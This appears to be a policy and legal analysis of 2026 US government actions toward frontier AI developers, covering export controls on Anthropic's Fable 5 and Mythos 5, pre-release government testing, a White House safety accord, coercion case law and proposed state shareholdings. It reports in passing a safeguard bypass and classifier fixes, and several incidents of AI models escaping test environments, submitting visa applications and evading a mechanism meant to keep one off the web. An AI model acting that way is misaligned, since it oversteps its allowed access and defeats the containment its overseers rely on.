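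Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, such as a Canadian in Chicago. Mistakes carried criminal penalties, so the company chose to cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that this might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Business customers would have faced a similar difficulty if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a customer might make a deemed export if its foreign staff used a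 controlled model or its software automatically sent their requests to one.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that inspectors can trace by serial number. That is a good objection to controls on software people can copy, but it applies less well to a model that runs on servers its developer controls. Anthropic could stop all use within hours, but it couldn't stop only the use the government had forbidden.

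### The charge of recklessness and Anthropic's reply

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the export controls. According to the official, the company dismissed the first warnings and said that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Sources close to Anthropic replied that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

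These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic could have been willing to repair the model but not to withdraw it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. A 90-minute deadline would also have left little time for repairs. Anthropic and the government mainly disagreed about whether the danger justified taking the model down before repairing it.

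Anthropic has published more evidence on this than the government has. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass gave hackers almost nothing new, and they could still use Kimi for the same tasks after Fable was withdrawn.

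Kessler told the House committee that the government assesses frontier models itself, and that this is the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in one report, and the company wanted its models back online. The comparison also can't rule out that someone would have developed the technique into something worse. Anthropic had said that testers would probably one day find a "universal" bypass, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Officials had also heard from Anthropic for months that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher,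 as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Still, every developer's safeguards have weaknesses of this kind, and Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

The government did not apply the same restriction to every developer, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Some observers therefore suspected that the order was a continuation of Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by posting that "every passing day" proved him right to have thrown Anthropic out. Yet two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about the models as well as annoyed with Anthropic. Their bad relationship with the company probably mattered most on the first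 afternoon, when they decided how long to wait before sending the letter.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick in person, while Amodei stayed out of the talks. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that his absence reduced friction. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

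On 26 June, Lutnick made the first concession. He exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again. His letter did not mention Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards returned before the one with more. This suggests that the government was choosing who could use the models as well as regulating what they can do, because officials can vet a hundred organisations that defend critical infrastructure but not the hundreds of millions of people who, according to Anthropic, could use Fable.

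On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back online the next day. He wrote in his announcement that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Yet an executive order the president had signed four weeks earlier described government review of new models as voluntary. After the withdrawal, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to other Glasswing members, American and foreign, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on which of them could have it.

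### What Anthropic changed and promised

The main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI system that watches a conversation and blocks requests that look dangerous. Anthropic already set its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, so that a user who slipped past them would usually reach only harmless material. The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags more ordinary coding and debugging requests by mistake, and Opus 4.8 then answers those instead of Fable. Anthropic maintained that the bypass was minor, but to block it, the company made its product worse for some legitimate users.

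The company also published four sets of commitments to the government. It said they combined existing work with new proposals but did not separate the two, so the table's last column relies partly on the company's wording.

| Measure | When | New or existing |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study bypasses | At launch | Existing |
| A privacy policy that allows the collection of nationality data | During the order | New |
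| The stricter classifier | During the order | New |
| Early government access to models and safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers | 30 June | An expansion of nearly two years of joint testing |
| Telling officials about serious bypasses and misuse, and showing them threat reports before publication | 30 June | Unclear, except that Anthropic will also join a clearinghouse for software flaws created in June |
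| Dedicated teams and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research | 30 June | Mostly new; Anthropic called it a substantial increase |
| Work on a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry | 30 June | Apparently new |

*License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports the change to the privacy policy and presumes that Anthropic made it to comply with the order. Nationality data would let the company obey a future order without shutting out Americans. It would also greatly reduce the drawbacks for the government of issuing one.

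The commitments on staff and computing power affect decisions that the June order never mentioned. Computing power is scarce, so giving some to government testers leaves Anthropic with less to use for training or sell to customers. Anthropic has not said how much it will set aside, so it is hard to tell whether the commitment is a real burden or a gesture.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to "adhere to its commitments". Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work diligently with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson report in the New York Times that it also promised to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. The largest addition was the coverage of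 future models, since the June order had covered only two models. No statute defines what working "diligently" requires, and in practice the Commerce Department would be the first to judge whether Anthropic had done it.

Anthropic soon relaxed some of the technical restrictions. In early September it released updated Fable and Mythos models and said that medical and biology questions would trigger 85 per cent fewer interventions and that some users would see roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company seems to have regained a good deal of control over how cautious its models are.

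### Whether the law allowed it

Lutnick cited two authorities. The first, a section of the 2018 Act, permits "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, a regulation (section 744.22), lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

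Just Security's analysis, written before the letter became public, concluded that private "is informed" letters were not new but that one this broad was unprecedented. The published text made that breadth harder to defend. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Lutnick used a rule about military spies from a few countries to restrict civilians from every country. He also did not explain what those spies would do with the models.

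A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. When a customer types a request and gets an answer, the model's weights never leave the company's servers. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the BIS website. A 2016 BIS rule added that potential access to technology does not by itself amount to a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

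One of Commerce's two possible answers is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this to Claude, so the risk is real. But the Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work back from it to something like its source code. Distillation would also be a better reason to restrict bulk access by foreign AI labs than to restrict everyone's access.

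The other answer, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that some of a model's outputs are controlled technology, such as instructions that help someone build a regulated hacking tool. This avoids the problem of access, because the user receives the output. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and identified no such outputs. Rozenshtein thought the government's framework was at least plausible on its face, unlike the supply-chain designation, but said a ban on all foreign access would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

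The government's case is strongest for restricting foreign employees who can handle the weights, because weights come closest to what the law means by technology. But the department had weakened even that case in May 2025, when it dropped a Biden-era rule that would have put the weights of advanced models on the control list. The government's case is weakest for restricting ordinary foreign customers, which is the restriction that forced the worldwide shutdown.

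Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the procedure in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology, and whether models still on sale had the same abilities. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not settle whether Commerce could skip the process attached to the emerging-technology power, which Lutnick had also cited.

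No court has ruled on the export order. Legion, which makes litigation software with Anthropic's models and has staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented it. Anthropic never sued. HSF Kramer takes this as a sign that cooperation can produce faster and better results than litigation. Cooperation was not clearly faster, since Anthropic had won its first order against the Pentagon blacklisting 17 days after suing. Negotiating did spare Anthropic a second public fight with the administration, but it left the government's power untested in court.

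### Customers, investors and allies

Firms that had built the two models into their daily operations had to stop in the middle of tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* says that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Ordinary plans for a supplier's failure did not help much, because Anthropic was operating normally but was not allowed to serve these customers. HSF Kramer now advises companies that depend on American models to review their contracts and prepare for a sudden loss of access.

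The order came weeks after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation of $965 billion. The forecaster FutureSearch cut its estimated chance of the company pricing its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88 per cent to about 78 per cent. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its main product at short notice. This is one forecaster's judgment during the ban, and ten points is a fairly modest drop for a company that had just lost its two best models.

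Foreign governments had more lasting reasons to worry. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it showed why the European Union needed its own AI. The think tank CEPA argued that the order, which was meant to stop hackers, had hurt the people defending against them while Chinese competitors gained ground.

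*Sovereign by necessity?* compares the episode with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, and that possibility was enough for Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate, because a navigation system stays useful for decades while a leading model is out of date within months, and because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier systems. For now, most allies can complain, bargain for guarantees or run open models themselves. The last option may mean using Chinese models, an outcome the Commerce Department did not want.

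### Whether the power has been used again

No other letter of this kind to an AI developer appears to have become public. BIS does not publish such letters, but one that took a popular model offline would be hard to hide. The government limited GPT-5.6 through a request it made to OpenAI while Fable 5 was still banned.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that developers had now seen that the bureau could restrict their models if they stayed outside the voluntary review, according to S&P Global. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies rather than through rules that apply to everyone. A developer can read a rule before it plans a launch, but Anthropic learned what the government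 objected to three days after its launch, and then only in outline.

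## Government access before release: the June 2026 order and the September accord

The voluntary review that Kessler described to Congress began as a small testing programme. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, so it could study their abilities and risks and suggest safety improvements. The Trump administration renamed the office CAISI in June 2025, and the testing continued.

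The companies benefited too. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken control of a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had no power to stop a launch, so companies risked little by letting it test their products.

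Joe Biden's administration had also used the Defense Production Act to demand reports on the largest training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. So when Anthropic's Mythos raised fears about hacking in 2026, officials had only voluntary arrangements to build on. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House was ready to sign an order in late May and had already invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

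### What the June order asks for

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a scheme with four steps:

1. The government tests models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
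2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait much longer. The order protects the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, but doesn't define "access". Officials might send questions to a model on the company's servers, as an ordinary customer does, or they might want a version without safeguards. The order sets no standard for models to meet and gives no official the power to reject one. It also covers only cyber abilities, so it wouldn't apply to a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses.

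The order moved the main role in the system from CAISI, a civilian office, to the NSA, an intelligence agency. It does not name CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department, through NIST, only a consultative role. The NSA is part of the Pentagon and breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at finding security flaws. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

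A company that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order. The order also states that section 3 does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this limit applies only to that section. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing powers intact and prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This did not contradict the text of the order, but a developer who had read it on 2 June could reasonably have expected that no licence would be required.

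The agencies' 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking the president to publish the resulting framework, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The coalition objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier models. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials treat developers alike, and for new developers to know what officials will ask of them.

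### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Unlike the June order, which covers what the government may see before a release, the accord is mostly about how companies supervise themselves.

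| | CAISI agreements, 2024 | June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company provides | Access to major new models | Access to models with advanced cyber abilities | Safety controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and board oversight |
| Who receives it | CAISI | Federal agencies | A committee of the company's own board |
| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | During training and deployment |
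| If the company declines | No legal penalty | No penalty under the order, but other laws still apply | No legal penalty |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the controls should track a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had got out of test environments. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

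In October, the administration announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up on the accord. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Its vice-chairs include Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and antitrust agency. The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This went beyond the accord signed two weeks earlier, whose four commitments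 did not include reporting incidents to the government.

The accord contained no dates, but the task force met the six companies on 3 December and announced some deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a reprint of a Reuters report. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before any auditing has begun.

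### Who chooses the auditors and who reads their reports

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor and the staff who run and check the controls report to the independent committee of the company's board. None of the accord's four commitments includes showing the auditor's reports to the government or the public.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit a frontier model, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Without such rules, an auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Or the company could agree a narrow scope with the auditor and advertise a favourable report that leaves out the main dangers. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment, so stricter rules would probably bring it business, but the accord does leave these points undefined. The voluntary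 commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in 2023 had a similar gap. O'Brien and Miller reported that some of those commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law bars those auditors from selling them many other services, a federal board inspects the auditors' work, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The accord copies this system's committee of company directors but omits these three safeguards.

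As written, the accord takes very little independence away from the companies. Each company's board still decides how to respond to a bad report, including whether to release the model. But the audits create documents that officials can ask for later. The FTC can compel a company to produce records in an investigation, and its chairman now sits on the task force that set the deadlines. A company that expects officials to read a report may think harder before ignoring it, but it may also hire an auditor who puts less in writing.

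### When a request becomes coercion

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in censorship cases. Officials may try to persuade a private company, but they may not suppress speech by threatening the company with the powers of the state. Persuasion and threats are hard to tell apart when officials never issue a formal order.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. But in its letters it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation, mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and noted that the police had the lists. A police officer then visited to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and withdrew unsold copies from shops. Rhode Island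 argued that the commission was only giving advice. The Court looked "through forms to the substance" and held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the principle to a financial regulator. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's head of financial regulation, had pressed insurers and banks to drop it after a school shooting in Florida. The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. It drew on four factors that lower courts use to distinguish persuasion from coercion, none of which decides a case alone.

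| Factor | What the NRA alleged | Dealings with AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Vullo told Lloyd's, an insurance market, that she was less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups | Officials made a request of OpenAI over GPT-5.6; the task force used harsher language in October |
| Power over the company | Her department could investigate and fine insurers | The government can require export licences, exclude suppliers and choose trusted partners |
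| Whether the company saw a threat | Lloyd's agreed to end its business with gun groups | OpenAI complied and said it did not want the process to become the default |
| Mention of consequences | She linked lenient enforcement to cooperation | Kessler said developers had now seen that his bureau could restrict models that stayed outside the review |

By this test, the June order is not coercive on its face. The GPT-5.6 request is more borderline because it came so soon after the export order. Kessler's remark would be a company's best evidence of pressure, since he made the connection himself.

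The government has many other ways to hurt a company that refuses, and a chief executive may think of them even if no official mentions them. Eight AI companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks by May 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Nvidia needs licences to export its most advanced chips to China. SpaceX needs federal permission for each rocket launch and sells many of those launches to the government. New data centres can need federal permits for power lines or to build on public land.

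A request plausibly stops being voluntary when a company that refuses would lose something unrelated to the request. An agency that won't buy a model until its testers have examined it is setting an ordinary condition of sale, but if it hints that the developer's chip imports may run into trouble, it is using its power over imports to get access to the model. Judge Lin made a similar distinction in the Pentagon case, when she left the department free to choose another supplier but blocked the wider punishment. Companies rarely get a clear hint, though, and managers will comply just as quickly when they wrongly imagine a threat.

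Even with good evidence, a developer might lose. *Bantam* and *Vullo* protect speech, and the courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. The government would argue that it was concerned about cyberattacks, not anyone's opinions. That defence would be much stronger if it had delayed a launch than if it had suppressed a research paper.

A company that has given in to a regulator also seldom wants to sue it. In *Vullo* the plaintiff was the NRA, not the insurers. The equivalent in AI would be a customer or researcher whom officials had kept from using a model. That plaintiff could fail for the same reason as the social media users in *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, who could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. OpenAI has its own safety reasons for staged releases and would probably cite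 them. In 2025 a federal appeals court limited the NRA's own success by holding that Vullo was immune from its claim for damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### The cryptography disclosure

A company's decision to publish research is easier to defend as speech than its decision to release a model. The government can still become involved in a decision to publish without issuing an order, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), released on 5 December, announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses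 pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Officials had already made parts of this public. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The next day, in the announcement about auditors, the White House said the task force and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the weaknesses from the US government and confirmed they were real, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

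Security researchers normally report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publish once a fix is available. A cipher is harder to fix than a single program, because thousands of organisations may use it and each must replace it separately. It was sensible to start with the government, because NIST sets the American standards and the government runs many of the networks most at risk. Withholding the details also did defenders limited harm, because an organisation can move to the post-quantum standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with its current encryption.

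The government's interests in a broken cipher conflict, because it wants to protect its own messages and read other people's. Officials decide largely in secret, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. If the government learns of a weakness months before everyone else, the NSA can use it against foreign targets while ordinary users of the same cipher stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. Outside cryptographers cannot check the claim that there is no immediate danger.

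Nothing public suggests that officials forced either company to keep quiet. The June order creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, but taking part is voluntary, and neither the order nor the accord requires companies to report mathematical discoveries. Anthropic had promised in June to tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards, but a mathematical discovery is not one of those. The two companies may simply have thought publication was dangerous, and most cryptographers would probably have wanted some delay.

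There is a precedent in an earlier dispute over cryptography. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The researchers could ignore the agency's advice, and they had much less to lose than a company that needs the government's goodwill to launch its next model. The new practice will be tested when a developer wants to publish and officials still object. *Bantam* would then give the developer a stronger argument than it would in a dispute over a delayed launch.

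### Too weak, or too much power for officials

Critics who want binding rules see the accord as self-regulation, even with the president's signature. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies and had not always worked. For example, OpenAI had disclosed that a model involved in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

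The case for mandatory tests is that a company can easily accept testing when it expects to pass, but may not act on an inconvenient result. If a tester finds a serious danger a week before a profitable launch, a voluntary scheme works only if every important developer has joined and the company is willing to lose money while its competitors go ahead. Opponents usually reply that nobody yet knows how to write a good test for every danger, and that a bad mandatory test could delay useful models while missing harmful ones. That is a better reason to begin with a few well-understood risks, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, than to leave the decision to each company.

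Other critics worry about how officials might use their discretion. Under the June framework the government helps choose who gets a powerful model first, and early access can be very valuable to a bank or a security firm. Officials could favour friendly companies or punish a developer for its politics, and the secrecy would make this hard to detect. The scheme may also favour large developers, which can afford government liaison teams and audits. Desai warns that the cost of assurance could shut out smaller firms.

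Both criticisms can be right, because the system has few fixed requirements and a lot of room for informal pressure. A developer may release a dangerous model without breaking any rule in the order or the accord, while another may delay a safer model because of a phone call from an official. A published law could reduce both problems by specifying the tests, giving officials 30 days to object with written reasons, and letting the company appeal to a court. That would be a form of licensing, which the June order disclaims. It would limit companies more than the accord formally does, but they would know when the government had to let them proceed.

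The signatories accepted in the accord that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this at the time. If Congress made the existing commitments compulsory without changing them, every developer would have to hire an auditor but would still choose the auditor and keep the report.

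## Government shareholdings: Intel, US Steel and the stakes proposed in AI companies

The September accord did not affect the ownership of AI companies, although Trump had said in June that the public might get a share of them. His administration had already taken shares in two large industrial companies, on almost opposite terms. It took about a tenth of Intel's stock and promised to vote with the board. At US Steel it took a single share, which pays nothing but lets the president veto certain decisions.

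### Intel: a large stake with little say

The government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already awarded the company under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. According to Intel's *Form 8-K Current Report* (2025), the Commerce Department agreed in August 2025 to pay out $8.9 billion. About $5.7 billion was grant money that Intel would now get sooner, and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares. Intel put the average price at $20.47, below the market price, and the stake at 9.9 per cent.

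Intel placed 158.7 million of those shares in escrow, to be released as the government pays the Secure Enclave money. If some of that money is never paid, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for free. It could therefore pay nothing for Secure Enclave and receive 79 million shares.

The government's promise to vote with the board has three exceptions. It can vote as it wishes on proposals that would:

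- breach the share agreement or the warrants;
- seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government;
- seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal.

The exception for Intel's relationship with the government is the broadest, because officials would be the first to judge what damages that relationship. But shareholders don't vote on most business decisions, such as which chips to make or whom to sell them to. On ordinary votes, the arrangement strengthens management by giving it a large block of votes that support it, and Intel warned its other shareholders that they would have less influence.

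The warrants have more effect on strategy because they let the government buy more shares if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry. They cover 240.5 million shares at $20 each and last five years. If Intel sold the foundry when its shares were trading at $40, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $9.6 billion.

The deal made Intel freer in one respect, because the Commerce Department agreed to treat most of the company's obligations under its old grant agreement as discharged. A subsidy with detailed conditions can restrict a company more than a shareholder that has promised to remain passive.

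The government's influence over Intel goes beyond the contract. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China, then praised him after they met. The deal gives the government no right to choose Intel's chief executive, but Trump had already put Tan's job in doubt without such a right. Intel also noted that no other agency had promised to support the deal, so having the Commerce Department as a shareholder does not protect the company from the rest of the government.

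Intel was also worried about foreign sales, which made up 76 per cent of its 2024 revenue. It warned that having a state shareholder could bring it under other countries' subsidy laws. A frontier developer could have the same problem, especially in Europe, where politicians already fear that Washington can switch off American models.

### US Steel: one share and a list of vetoes

The US government received its golden share in US Steel as one of the conditions for allowing a foreign takeover. The president can block such takeovers on national security grounds, and PublicSource reports that the prospect of a permanent block forced the buyer, Japan's Nippon Steel, to improve its terms. Nippon promised $11 billion of investment and accepted the golden share in June 2025. The law firm Cravath, citing press reports, describes it as a single preferred share with no economic benefit, which the government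 cannot sell or transfer.

The share gives Trump the right to appoint an independent director and to veto several kinds of decision:

- cutting Nippon's promised investment;
- changing US Steel's name or moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh;
- moving production or jobs out of the United States;
- closing or idling plants;
- buying competing businesses.

Unusually, the veto belongs to Trump personally while he is president. US Steel's charter requires written consent from him or his representative, and the power passes to federal agencies only when he leaves office, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*. In a letter of 20 November 2025, Trump wrote that he held the golden share and named William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise its powers. Golden shares are more common in Europe. David Plotinsky,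 who once led the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it is not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.

The government threatened to use its golden share in US Steel about three months after getting it. In September 2025 US Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there in November. It planned to keep paying the roughly 800 employees. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick called US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, and told him that Trump would use the golden share to stop the plan. US Steel dropped the plan and said it would keep supplying the plant.

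US Steel's managers had apparently concluded that idling the plant while still paying its workers made more business sense than running it. The government overruled them by phone, without issuing a written veto or publishing its reasons. The cost to the company is hard to judge, because in December it announced that it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City. Demand may have improved, or managers may have decided to make steel there because they could not idle the plant.

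### The stakes proposed in AI companies

In the first week of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50 per cent stake in AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Days later, Trump confirmed that officials were also considering stakes. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes him describing concepts in which "pieces could be given to the American public". He also said that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart". Later that month, *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Trump was still pursuing the idea and thought Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success.

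OpenAI had been discussing with the White House for more than a year a plan to donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to American households. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the donation at between 1 and 5 per cent, with no taxpayer money involved. In April OpenAI had published a paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest both in frontier developers and in companies that use AI. Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* cites a Financial Times report that by July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that every leading AI company give up 5 per cent.

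Requiring the same percentage from every AI company would protect OpenAI from being the only one to dilute its shareholders. The stakes would still not be equivalent, because OpenAI's main business is AI, while five per cent of Google's parent company would include large businesses other than frontier models, such as Google Search and YouTube. Taking a share in Google's AI division alone would require a separate company or a formula for dividing the profits.

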